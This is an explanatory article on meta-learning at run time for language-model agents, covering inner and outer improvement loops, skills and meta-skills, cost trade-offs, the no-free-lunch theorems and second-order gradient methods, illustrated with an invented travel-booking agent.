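# Optimising the improvement procedure itself: meta-learning at run time

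## What is an improvement procedure, and what does it mean to improve one?

Meta-learning is the study of AI systems that improve how they learn. In recent years, much of this work has moved to agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment form. Many agents now learn from their successes and failures. The method that turns this experience into changes to the agent is its *improvement procedure*. Engineers usually write this procedure, and it usually stays fixed afterwards. Meta-learning at *run time*, the period in which a system is working on its tasks, revises the procedure based on the effects of the changes it made to the agent.

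### One failed booking at three levels

An invented example shows the parts of an improvement procedure. A company uses an agent to book travel for its staff. An employee asks for a flight on 5 April. The agent finds one, types 05/04 into the airline's form and pays. The airline is American and its form puts the month first, so the ticket is for 4 May.

The agent that does the booking is the *executor*. The record of its attempt, from the request through every search and click to the ticket, is a *trace*. The company's score for that trace is its *utility*, which might be 1 if the ticket matches the request and 0 if it does not. A company could also deduct something for a high price or wasted steps. *You Live More Than Once* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three terms for agents in general and measures utility by success, efficiency or whatever score a benchmark supplies.

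The agent has not yet learned from its mistake and would probably repeat it if it got the same request tomorrow. The improvement procedure in this example is a second call to a language model, which an engineer has instructed to read each failed trace, find the cause, and write and store a short piece of advice. From the failed booking it produces the line "On booking forms, enter the month before the day." That line is a *skill*, a reusable piece of text or code that comes from past traces and that the executor sees on later tasks. The skill goes into the *harness*, which is everything around the language model: prompts, tools, memory and control code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness a scaffold and describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and Σ is the scaffold.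 Adding the skill changes Σ but not θ. As more trip requests come in, the procedure reads more traces and writes more skills. This repeated use of the improvement procedure on the executor is the *inner loop*.

A week later someone needs a train ticket from a French site, which puts the day before the month. The executor follows its new skill and books the wrong date, though it would have booked the right one without the skill.

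An engineer could delete the bad line, but the procedure would still draw general advice from single accidents, and would do the same with hotels and visas. An *outer loop* addresses that fault. It records every skill with the results of the later tasks on which the executor saw it, and every few dozen trips a language model reviews the record. Suppose that skills based on one failure lowered utility about as often as they raised it, while skills supported by two or more traces mostly helped. The outer loop then adds a rule that isn't specific to travel to the improvement procedure's own instructions: require two confirming cases. The procedure now writes nothing after one wrong date, so a second American form leads to a second wrong ticket before any skill is written. By then the record also holds several European bookings in which the day rightly came first, and the procedure writes narrower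 advice that fits all of them: check which order the form expects.

HiSME, a system built by Li and colleagues, learned much the same rule on simulated tool-use tasks. It learned to turn certain observations into skills only when "at least two independent traces" supported them. Li and colleagues call a rule like this, which guides the improvement procedure rather than the executor, a *meta-skill*.

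Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, write one step of the inner loop as *c*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*ₜ, *S*ₜ), where *c* is the text that steers the executor, *S* is a summary of how the latest batch of tasks went, and *f* is the improvement procedure. The inner loop applies *f* repeatedly, while an outer loop replaces *f* with a different procedure.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) distinguishes capability improvement, in which the method of adaptation stays fixed, from meta-improvement, which changes the method. It counts a new *f* as a meta-improvement only if *f* governs later attempts at improvement and there is evidence that those attempts go better. An agent's current performance is therefore poor evidence that its improvement procedure is good. Chen and colleagues score each edit to an agent by the difference it makes, not by the agent's final score. In their example,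 one edit lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 70%, and another raises an agent's accuracy from 30% to 60%. Ranking the edits by final score would put the first ahead, even though it made the agent worse.

To measure that difference fairly, the company needs bookings that neither loop has used, because a procedure can look good by storing the answers to trips it has already seen. *Held-out tasks* are tasks kept out of the improvement process and used only to measure its result. The term is used more loosely in the literature. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, every proposed change has to pass a test on "held-out" tasks before the system keeps it. Because those tasks help determine which changes are kept, a fair final measurement would need a further set.

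Most systems with an inner loop have no outer loop. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) found in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that most self-improving agents apply one fixed learning mechanism to every task. One of their examples is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It sets its own goals and builds a library of skills, stored as small programs, but the way it acquires skills never changes. According to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the same is true of programs that improve prompts. Researchers write the code, and it doesn't change while the agent learns.

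### A short history

The idea is much older than the agents. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all such activities could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good acknowledged that he had no blueprint. Schmidhuber (1987) came closer to a method in the thesis *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. He argued that a system that learns how to learn should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, and should then go on to further levels. Schmidhuber concedes that his experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers available were too weak to make one likely. One inspiration for the thesis was EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program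 of the early 1980s, which stored its own rules of thumb as objects that it could rewrite and test. According to Ren and colleagues, EURISKO relied heavily on its user to interpret the output and prune unproductive rules by hand, so in effect a person did the judging in the outer loop.

In the 2010s researchers rebuilt the idea with neural networks. *Meta-Policy Gradients*, Lange's survey of that work, describes the two loops in the form that later authors inherited. The inner loop runs through one agent's "lifetime" of learning, and the outer loop uses the results of that lifetime to adjust the learning algorithm. These adjustments were numerical. In MAML, the outer loop adjusted the network's starting weights, while in RL² the internal dynamics of a recurrent network served as the learning algorithm. Lange argues that in both methods the learned algorithm is hard to separate from the agent,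 hard to interpret, and limited in how well it transfers to new problems.

Once language models could steer agents with plain English instructions, the improvement procedure could also be written in English and edited by another call to the model. Promptbreeder, from 2023, evolved the instructions for rewriting prompts along with the prompts, and judged those instructions by how well the resulting prompts performed. STOP, from the same year, ran a program that improves other programs on its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose over the iterations with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. Hyperagents, in 2026, put the agent and its improver into one program that can edit every part of itself. By then, the editable text could also include much more than a single instruction. In MetaSkill-Evolve, a system described in *Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026), it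 covers how to analyse failures, which past experience to retrieve, how to divide the budget, and how to propose and revise skills.

### Why the weights stay fixed

Every change in the booking example was a change to text, and much of the field works this way. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) lists GEPA and TextGrad among the systems that rewrite an agent's prompt from feedback, and ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine among those that also edit its code. All of these systems leave the model's weights frozen. The paper also lists systems, such as TTRL, that update weights while in use, through reinforcement learning (training by reward), so the choice to edit text instead needs reasons.

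Access is the plainest one. Most developers reach the strongest models over a network and never hold the weights.

To find the cost of weight training, *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) repeated an earlier training run for mathematics problems on a model with 32 billion weights. It took roughly 20,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about $10,000 at rental prices. Learning in text on the same kind of problem cost less than a hundredth of that. The cost comparison is informative, but the higher test scores for learning in text are not much use for choosing between the methods, because the text was given to DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a far larger model that was already strong. Text also has a running cost that weights do not, because the model has to reread the skills on every task.

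Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the weights as a slower and more stable way to consolidate what an agent has learned across many tasks. If the month-first skill turns out badly, the company deletes a line. It can't delete a weight update separately like this, and returning to an older copy of the model also removes everything else the model has learned since. The company can also read the skill before the executor uses it, which nobody can do with a change to several billion numbers.

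Chen and colleagues add that frozen weights avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks erodes old abilities. The model does keep its abilities, but the agent can still get worse at old tasks if it is given bad text. The month-first skill made the executor get a French booking wrong that it would otherwise have handled, even though the weights hadn't changed. Because they hadn't changed, removing the skill's text restores the old ability.

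Text also has limits. A skill can direct abilities the model already has, but it is doubtful how often it can supply a missing one. *Dalek* cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which, with equal feedback and computing budgets, automatic changes to the harness did not consistently beat the simpler approach of using more computation on each attempt.

### Three times at which the procedure can learn

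Surveys of the field usually focus on when the executor changes. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) both distinguish change within one task from change that carries over to later ones. For example, an agent changes within a task when it sees "4 May" on the confirmation page and corrects the date before paying, and it carries a change over when it stores a skill for the next trip. The improvement procedure can stay fixed in both cases. When the *procedure* learns is a separate matter. It can learn before deployment, between runs, or during use.

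Chen and colleagues take the first. They use reinforcement learning to train a small language model as the improver, rewarding each edit by the change in the executor's score, and then fix the improver's weights as well. They tested it on questions that a fixed executor with 4 billion weights had to translate into database queries. Averaged over five databases, the executor got 57.2% right with its starting prompt, 62.2% when the untrained improver edited the prompt, 65.2% when GPT-5 did, and 67.3% when the trained improver did. The five-point gain from training is more informative than the two-point lead over GPT-5, because the small model before and after training differs only in its skill at improving. The weakness of learning in advance is that this skill depends on what the training tasks covered. If none of them contained a booking form, the two-case rule would have to come from another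 source.

A system can also revise its procedure between runs. In *Infinity Machine*, a "meta agent" reads the evidence from recent runs, looks for weaknesses and proposes one bounded edit, along with a prediction of which failures it will fix. A part of the program that the meta agent cannot alter tests the edit and checks the prediction. The files it can propose to edit include its own prompt and procedure, so one accepted change can alter how later changes are made. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², which follows a similar timetable. It searches over versions of a research agent's harness code and scores each version by how well the agent then does research on a fixed budget. Revising between runs allows old and new versions to attempt the same tasks for comparison. A travel company would need simulated bookings for this, since it cannot buy the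 same ticket twice to see which procedure does better.

The third possibility is revising the procedure during use, as HiSME does after every five tasks. The boundary between use and training is not always obvious. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it by when the benefit arrives. An improvement counts as learning during use only if the agent already in use gets better. If the company saves its traces in March and uses them in a separate training run that produces a replacement agent in June, the improvement counts as training, even though the data came from real bookings.

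Learning during use is the hardest of the three to do well, because the evidence arrives only once and in whatever order the tasks come. The Carnegie Mellon thesis *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies the strict form, in which an agent meets each task once, its actions have lasting consequences and a retry may be impossible. It tests two prompt improvers that keep their own memory from task to task. One of them learns some lessons from offline retries first, then keeps learning during use.

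## Why might a procedure designed by people be flawed?

An outer loop requires extra model calls and can make a procedure worse, so it is only worth building if the existing procedure falls well short of what it could do. Li and colleagues argue that it probably does. Most people already accept that the executor will be imperfect at first, which is why the agent has an inner loop. They apply the same reasoning to the inner loop's procedure, which people wrote before they had seen any results from it and may also have got wrong.

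### The argument as arithmetic

Li and colleagues write the expected utility of an executor, Exe, as *J*₀(Exe). This is the average score it would get over all the tasks it might face, allowing for the fact that it may act differently each time it attempts the same one. The executor that goes into use, Exe₀, usually scores less than the best executor of its kind. The gap is its residual:

*e*₀ = max *J*₀(Exe) − *J*₀(Exe₀)

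An improvement procedure, Evo, narrows that gap by writing skills. Its own score is the utility it adds:

*J*₁(Evo) = average of [*J*₀(Exe₀ with the final skills) − *J*₀(Exe₀)]

The formula takes an average because the same procedure can write different skills from one run to the next. The procedure that the engineer wrote, Evo₀, then has a residual too:

*e*₁ = max *J*₁(Evo) − *J*₁(Evo₀)

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and the best executor of its kind would solve 90, so *e*₀ is 40 tasks. The engineer's procedure brings the agent to 70. The best procedure of its kind would bring it to 80, so *e*₁ is 10 tasks. The other ten tasks that the best executor would solve are beyond any procedure of this kind, perhaps because what they require can't be put into a written skill. The improved agent still fails 30 tasks, and a perfect outer loop could recover only ten of them.

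*J*₁ measures only how good the agent is at the end, but a company whose agent learns during use also pays for every wrong ticket. In the booking example, the two-case rule led to better advice but also to a second wrong ticket. That is worthwhile over thousands of trips, but over five trips the hasty procedure might do better. The best procedure therefore depends on how long the agent will be in use.

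### What a designer can get wrong

The inner loop can repair a single bad skill, but a flaw in the procedure keeps producing more. If a procedure writes 40 skills a month and generalises too hastily in a quarter of them, the system has ten new bad skills to find and repair every month, and each may do some damage before it is repaired. Li and colleagues' system had a mild form of this problem. Its skill-writing component kept producing near-duplicates, including several versions of the rule that the agent must press a vehicle's brake before starting the engine.

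Their other reason is that different domains need conflicting things. Data processing benefits from general functions, because code that tidies any column of dates is useful on thousands of files. Where safety matters, a narrow checklist may be better. An agent that adjusts drug pumps in a hospital should probably not apply a lesson from one pump to all of them. A single procedure that compromises between these needs would produce skills too narrow for data processing and too broad for the pumps.

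An engineer who foresees the conflict can write a procedure with two branches, so this reason applies only where designers can't tell in advance which domains the agent will meet or what each one needs.

Some assumptions are harder to notice because they look like ordinary engineering. Many procedures run a fixed loop: propose a change, test it on a set number of tasks, and keep it if the score rises. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) point out in *FREEEvolve* that such a loop contains assumptions about noise, task difficulty, the order in which tasks are useful, and how much can run in parallel. Noise is the easiest to quantify. If an agent succeeds on about 60% of tasks and the loop tests each version once on 50 of them, chance alone typically moves the score by about seven percentage points, so the loop will often keep a useless change or discard a good one. Repeating each test would reduce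 this noise, but it would waste money on tasks where the agent behaves the same way every time.

The other assumptions fail in similar ways. Tasks that the agent always solves are little help in judging which version is better, so a loop that tests every version on every task runs too many tests when most tasks are easy. With five machines available, a loop that waits for each result before starting the next test leaves four idle. Kong and colleagues add that the right settings vary between agents and can change as evidence comes in.

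Systems that search for better programs provide some evidence for that last point. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes its own search strategy when progress stalls. The paper reports that small shifts to an arrangement that nearly works are effective in packing problems. But when the task was assigning AI models to graphics processors, refining a rule that picks the least busy processor soon stopped helping, and further progress required treating the task as a bin-packing problem.

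The best strategy also changed within a single run. On a task that involved filtering a noisy signal, a fixed strategy of building on randomly chosen earlier programs raised the score from 0.499 to 0.530 and then stalled. EvoX started with the same strategy but changed it several times, and finished 34.1% higher. Large redesigns raised its score from about the 60th of its 100 attempts, but by the 90th they tended to lower it, and small adjustments brought the last improvement. This is a single illustrative run, and random selection is a weak baseline, but the result shows how a sensible setting can become outdated within one run.

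### How large is the residual?

Li and colleagues state without proof that *e*₁ > 0. It can't be negative, because the engineer's procedure is itself one of the candidates for the maximum. It is zero only if no procedure in the class does better, which is hard to believe when the procedure is a page of English that someone wrote in an afternoon. The inequality is therefore almost certainly true, but it is little help in deciding whether to build anything, because a residual of a hundredth of a task would also satisfy it.

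The size of *e*₁ depends on which procedures count as candidates, and Li and colleagues do not specify the class. Without limits, there may be no best procedure. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) collects results of this type for machines that learn patterns in streams of zeros and ones. For any such learner, another can learn everything the first can and more. A length limit solves this problem because there are only finitely many texts of up to, say, 10,000 words, and one of them must score at least as well as all the others.

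A generous limit creates a different problem. One of the texts it allows might happen to list the correct date order for every booking site in the world. A procedure with that list would score very well and so make *e*₁ large, but no outer loop could write it without first visiting the sites. As the class includes more candidates, the residual grows and an outer loop can realistically close less of it.

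It is more useful to look for a better procedure and measure how much better it is. If one is found, *e*₁ is at least as large as the difference, within measurement error. Kong and colleagues started from a short hand-written procedure that raised agents' scores by an average of 0.6 points across four benchmarks. A procedure learned by their outer loop raised the scores of fresh copies of the same agents by a further 6.9 points. This is good evidence of a residual, but the starting procedure was easy to improve on because they had deliberately left most decisions out of it. More carefully designed procedures leave less room for improvement. On one of the four benchmarks, a set of command-line tasks, the hand-designed procedure GEPA produced an agent that scored 84.7%, against 82.5% for the agent from their own outer-loop run, though the gap is within the variation between repeated tests.

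On some tasks, a better procedure may add little. Liu and colleagues found that with a strong model, random selection alone brought substantial improvements on a problem about moving data cheaply between cloud providers. The rule for choosing among candidates matters less when the model already writes good ones.

Li and colleagues also describe their argument in Bayesian terms, calling the executor a "flawed prior" and meta-skills the "posterior" that the system has learned. In statistics, a prior is a set of probabilities held before seeing the data, and a posterior is those probabilities after an update by Bayes' rule. A Bayesian booking agent might start with a 50% probability that an unfamiliar form puts the month first. Seeing an American form would raise that probability by a calculable amount, and seeing a French form would lower it. In Li and colleagues' system, a language model reads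 the evidence and writes a rule without computing such an update. The terms therefore mean only "before" and "after the traces came in", and they give the argument no mathematical guarantee.

### A break-even sum

Even a large residual is no reason to build an outer loop if closing it costs more than it is worth. The comparison takes four numbers. Let *C* be the one-off cost of learning the better procedure, *g* the increase in success rate that it brings over the old one, *v* the value of one more success, and *c* any extra running cost per task. The outer loop pays for itself after *n* tasks, where

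*n* = *C* / (*gv* − *c*)

The agent has a residual of 10 tasks in 100. If the outer loop corrects four of them, *g* is 0.04. Suppose the company values a correct booking at $20 more than a wrong one, the outer loop costs $300, and the longer instructions it produces add 10 cents to the cost of each booking. The net gain is then 80 − 10 = 70 cents per booking, and the company breaks even after about 430 bookings. If the loop corrects only one task in 100, the net gain is 10 cents and breaking even takes 3,000 bookings. If it corrects half a task in 100, the gain only covers the added running cost, and the company never recovers its $300.

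The result is very sensitive to *g*, which nobody knows beforehand. *C* should include mistakes that the agent makes while the outer loop tries out worse procedures. The gain should also be measured against a fair alternative. An engineer who spent an afternoon with the record of failed bookings might have added the two-case rule by hand, in which case only the gain beyond the engineer's version counts towards *g*.

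Published figures for token use vary a great deal. On 150 tool-use tasks, Li and colleagues used 11.50 million tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) while learning with an outer loop, about 1% more than the 11.35 million used by the same system with a fixed procedure. On 50 held-out tasks afterwards, the agent with the outer loop's skills used about 3,800 more tokens per task, so after roughly 40 tasks these extra tokens exceeded the extra used in learning. In Minecraft, the version with the outer loop used fewer tokens both while learning and afterwards. These totals include the executor's work, which gets longer or shorter as its skills change. Li and colleagues warn that the overhead is a real trade-off when an agent is short-lived or seldom reuses its skills.

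Kong and colleagues' outer loop gets 24 hours on five machines, ten times the machine time of an ordinary improvement run, which gets 12 hours on one machine. A company with a single agent to improve would probably do better to spend that time improving the agent directly. A company that expects to improve fifty agents could spread the time over all of them, if the learned procedure suits them all.

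The outer loop in EvoX was cheap. On a geometry problem about placing points so that no three form a small triangle, EvoX passed a score of 0.031 for less than $1 in model calls, while two systems with largely fixed strategies needed $7.60 and $15.40. GEPA, whose strategy is also fixed, passed 0.031 for less than $1 too, but it stopped at 0.0323, while EvoX reached 0.0339. Whether the outer loop was worth having on this problem depends on how much the user values the extra 0.0016.

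### The no-free-lunch theorems

The *no-free-lunch theorems* can look like a general proof that fixed procedures are inadequate. David Wolpert published the first of them in 1996, for methods that learn from examples. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved a counterpart for methods that search for good solutions.

Suppose the agent uses four booking sites, each of which can put either the month or the day first. The agent knows that the first three put the month first, and it has to guess about the fourth. Of the sixteen possible arrangements, only two fit what the agent has seen, and they differ only in the fourth site's order. A procedure that extends the pattern is right in one of them, and a procedure that guesses the opposite is right in the other. If the two arrangements are equally likely, each procedure has a 50% chance of being right. Wolpert's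 theorem extends this to all yes-or-no classification problems. Averaged over every possible problem, any learning method gets 50% of unseen examples right.

The version for search fits improvement procedures more closely, since they try one change after another and look at the scores. It states that for any two search methods A and B,

Σ E(Φ | *f*, *m*, A) = Σ E(Φ | *f*, *m*, B)

where the sum runs over every possible problem *f*, meaning every way of assigning scores to candidates. *m* is the number of different candidates that the method has tried, and Φ is any measure of how good their scores are. Whatever A gains over B on some problems, it loses on the rest. This holds even if A moves towards better scores and B deliberately moves towards worse ones.

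The theorems showing that no fixed procedure is best everywhere also apply to a procedure combined with an outer loop that adapts it. The combination is itself a fixed method, because it follows rules that someone set in advance to choose the next thing to try from a record of past results. The theorems therefore don't show that a procedure ought to adapt.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists who have the same list of favourite learning methods. One tests each method on data kept back from its training and uses the method that does best, a practice called cross-validation. The other runs the same tests but uses the method that does worst. Each scientist's whole procedure is itself a learning method, and averaged over all possible problems the two do equally well. An outer loop that keeps whichever procedure has the better record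 chooses in the same way as the first scientist, so the same result applies to it.

Wolpert and Macready have another result that applies even more directly to outer loops, because it holds for any single problem. Two search methods have each run for a while on the same problem, and a rule is used to choose which one continues. Averaged over all pairs of methods that could have produced the results so far, choosing the method with the better results works no better from then on than choosing the other. Even detailed knowledge of the problem therefore doesn't justify trusting a track record without some assumption about how the methods relate to the problem and to each other.

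Few people think that the assumption behind the theorems describes the world they work in. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it absurd for any real situation, because the world is full of structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, made this objection measurable. Data with a pattern can be compressed, since a short program can reproduce it, but almost no random data can. The chance that a random string of bits has a description at least *k* bits shorter than itself is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ, so fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Most of the real datasets that Goldblum and colleagues tested compressed well, including tables of figures compressed with networks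 designed for images.

They also found that choosing among learning methods by cross-validation works in practice. Even with many candidates, chance seldom led to the wrong choice, and gains in accuracy soon justified the effort of choosing. That is encouraging for outer loops, but comparing improvement procedures for an agent is harder because a single test may take a whole run of tasks, whereas a classifier can be tested on thousands of labelled examples in seconds.

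Wolpert accepts that real problems are not a uniform mixture, but replies that this alone doesn't justify any particular method. A method does well when its assumptions match the problems that come up, and someone who prefers simple patterns has assumed that the problems are simple. In *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) defends meta-induction, the strategy of relying on whichever prediction methods have done best so far. He objects that Wolpert's theorem rests on one starting assumption that is unfavourable to learning from experience. The dispute matters for the philosophy of induction, but an engineer can reasonably assume, without settling it, that next month's booking sites will resemble this month's.

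Goldblum and colleagues, however, use shared structure to argue that one flexible learner can serve very different domains, which is close to the opposite of Li and colleagues' claim that no fixed procedure will fit them all. An outer loop needs tasks that are similar enough for a procedure's past results to predict its future ones, but that differ from what the designer expected, or the original procedure would have been good enough. *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem* (Liu and Guyon, 2021) assumes the similarity by treating all tasks, past and future, as independent draws from one fixed distribution. That assumption no longer holds when, for example, a travel company opens an office in Tokyo, where dates usually start with the year.

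Kong and colleagues tested learned procedures on new kinds of tasks, with mixed results. Compared with the hand-written starting procedure, a procedure learned on customer-service conversations raised scores on two sets of abstract puzzles, from 56.5% to 64.3% and from 61.7% to 71.0%, but lowered the score on command-line tasks from 81.4% to 76.5%. A procedure learned on both customer-service and command-line tasks beat the starting procedure on all four benchmarks, although the average on command-line tasks rose by only about one point.

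## What are first-order and second-order information about utility?

An inner loop and an outer loop need different information. To improve the executor, the travel company's system needs a record of which bookings went wrong, but to improve the procedure, it needs a record of which corrections went wrong, which a list of failed bookings doesn't contain. Li and colleagues describe this difference in terms from mathematical optimisation. In their hierarchy, traces have order 0, creating and revising skills has order 1, and creating and revising meta-skills has order 2. They call skills "first-order information" about the utility of traces, and meta-skills "second-order information".

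In optimisation, zeroth-order information is the value of a function at a point, first-order information is its slope there, and second-order information is its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Newton's method, which uses curvature, can need far fewer steps than a method that uses slopes alone. If meta-skills were second-order information in this sense, an outer loop might bring a similar speed-up, but it might also have to estimate curvature from noisy data, which is difficult.

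### Gains and differences between gains

One reading of the orders needs only subtraction. *J*₀ is an average of utilities, and *J*₁ is a difference between two values of *J*₀, with and without the skills. Li and colleagues don't define a *J*₂, but the next step in the pattern is to compare the gains of two procedures:

*J*₂ = *J*₁(new procedure) − *J*₁(old procedure)

If the agent solves 50 of 100 tasks without skills, 70 with skills from the engineer's procedure and 74 with skills from a revised procedure that starts from the same bare agent, then *J*₁ is 20 for the old procedure and 24 for the new one, and *J*₂ is 4. The residual *e*₁ is the value of *J*₂ when the revised procedure is the best possible one. Li and colleagues' results on 50 held-out tool-use tasks are similar. The executor succeeded on 58% without skills, 76% with skills from the fixed procedure and 80% with skills from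 the full system, so *J*₁ is 18 points for the fixed procedure and 22 for the full system, and *J*₂ is 4 points.

So *J*₂ is a difference of differences, which is one fair meaning of "second-order". But the subtraction simplifies:

(74 − 50) − (70 − 50) = 74 − 70

When both procedures start from the same executor, the starting score cancels, so *J*₂ is the difference between the two final scores and nobody needs to measure the starting score. If the starting scores differ, they don't cancel, and final scores alone can mislead, as they did for the edit that lowered an agent's score from 80% to 70%.

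An agent in use has only one history, so it usually can't try two procedures from the same start. Li and colleagues' system instead compares gains within a single record. For each component that writes or revises skills, it stores every skill the component produced, with evidence of how that skill performed afterwards. The travel company's two-case rule came from a record like this. Each skill's effect is a difference, but the rule depends on a difference between average effects, comparing skills based on one failed booking with skills based on two or more. No single trace or skill contains that second difference.

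In practice, a language model reads each later trace and labels every skill given to the executor as helpful, harmful or neutral. It judges from that one trace, without a second attempt that leaves the skill out. The label is therefore the model's opinion of whether the skill helped or hurt, not a measurement of its effect. Li and colleagues list wrong labels among their system's limitations.

### Where second derivatives appear

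Li and colleagues use the term "first-order" by analogy with adjusting a model's weights. If the executor's weights could change, the standard way to improve it would be to move them a short distance in the direction that raises *J*₀ fastest. The weights are fixed, so they treat writing skills as an approximation to that step. Looking at a learner whose settings are numbers helps to show whether the analogy extends to second order.

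Write *x* for those numbers. The gradient ∇*J*(*x*) is the list of slopes: how fast the score *J* rises as each number increases. One step of learning moves *x* uphill to a new point,

*x*′ = *x* + *a*∇*J*(*x*)

where *a* is the step size. This is about the simplest improvement procedure there is. An outer loop could make the result *J*(*x*′) better in two ways, by changing the start *x* or by changing the step size *a*.

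MAML changes the start. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, train a network's starting weights so that it does well after a step of learning on a new task, whatever its score before that step. They therefore need the slope of *J*(*x*′) with respect to *x*. Imagine nudging the start by a tiny amount *d*. The end point shifts by *d* as well, but it also shifts because the slope is slightly different at the new start. The slope changes by *Hd*, where *H*, known as the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. In total the end point moves by (*I* + *aH*)*d*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The gradient with respect to the start is then

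(*I* + *aH*)∇*J*(*x*′)

with *H* taken at the original start. Finn and colleagues describe this as "a gradient through a gradient", and it costs them an extra pass through the network. If learning takes several steps, a factor of this kind appears for every one of them, as Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) show in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. In this case second-order information means exactly what it means in calculus.

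The step size behaves differently. If *a* grows by a tiny amount, the end point moves a little further along the slope at *x*. That slope stays the same, because *x* has not moved. The derivative of the gain with respect to *a* is therefore

∇*J*(*x*) · ∇*J*(*x*′)

which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, tune step sizes with this product, and their method only has to keep one extra gradient in memory. No second derivative comes into it.

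Learning a good start, which belongs to the executor, takes second derivatives, while learning a good step size for the next step takes none, even though the step size belongs to the improvement procedure. This is close to the opposite of what one would expect from the hierarchy. Other settings of the improvement procedure can also be learned without second derivatives. *Optimistic Meta-Gradients*, by Flennerhag, Zahavy and colleagues, gives the general formula for any update rule with adjustable settings. The derivative with respect to the settings is the product of how the update changes with them and the gradient after the update. If the rule uses only slopes at the current point, neither factor contains a second derivative of the score.

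### A step that suits one task and ruins another

A small example makes this concrete. It is easier to follow with an error to reduce than with a score to raise, so let

*f*(*x*) = (*h*/2)*x*²

This is a bowl with its lowest point at *x* = 0. The slope at *x* is *hx* and the second derivative is *h* everywhere, so a larger *h* means a steeper bowl. A downhill step takes *x* to (1 − *ah*)*x*, which multiplies the error by (1 − *ah*)². Starting from *x* = 1, three step sizes give these results on two tasks:

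| Step size | Error on the steep task (*h* = 4), from 2 | Error on the shallow task (*h* = 1), from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.405 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 18 | 0 |

A step of 1 solves the shallow task at once. On the steep task, the same step overshoots from 1 to −3 and makes the error nine times larger. From the same starting point, the rule "take a step of 1" therefore yields a gain of 0.5 on one task and −16 on the other. The best single step for the pair is about 0.26, which nearly solves the steep task but leaves more than half of the error on the shallow one. This is the simplest form of the conflict between data processing and drug pumps, and an outer loop can resolve it only by learning a different step for each task.

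Every further step of 1 on the steep task multiplies the error by nine again. In *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025) report a bowl-shaped test problem like this one, on which the error rose as high as 10³⁰ while the outer loop was still learning the step size and fell quickly afterwards.

An outer loop can find the right step without knowing *h*. On the steep task with a step of 0.1, the slope is 4 before the step and 2.4 after it. Both are positive, so the step stopped short of the bottom and a longer one would have been better. With a step of 1, the slope goes from 4 to −12. The sign has changed, so the step went past the bottom. With a step of 0.25, the slope afterwards is zero, so the loop settles there. This value is 1/*h*, the inverse of the second derivative.

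So the learned step size reflects the curvature, even though the procedure never computes a second derivative. Two slopes from different places are enough to find it. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 0.6 the slope fell from 4 to 2.4, so the curvature is 1.6 divided by 0.4, which is 4. Chu and colleagues prove a version of this for problems with many dimensions, where a matrix replaces the single step size. The matrix converges to the inverse of the Hessian at the best point, provided that the function is suitably bowl-shaped, its curvature changes smoothly and the steps explore every direction. An outer loop can thus acquire second-order information by comparing first-order measurements across steps.

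The same effect helps explain why a simpler version of MAML worked nearly as well as the full one in tests that Nichol and colleagues report on Mini-ImageNet, which measures learning to recognise images from a few examples. The factor with *H* takes a lot of computation, so this first-order version leaves it out and uses only the gradient after the step. Their analysis shows that this gradient already reflects some of the curvature, because it is measured at a different point. For small steps, the first-order version contains on average half of the full version's curvature correction. On the steep task with a step of 0.1, the slope at the start is 4, the first-order version gives 2.4 and the exact derivative is 1.44.

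With a step of 1, the exact derivative is 36, but the approximation without *H* gives −12, which would move the start in the wrong direction. Leaving out *H* is therefore safe only when the steps are small enough for the curvature. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives general conditions under which leaving it out does no harm.

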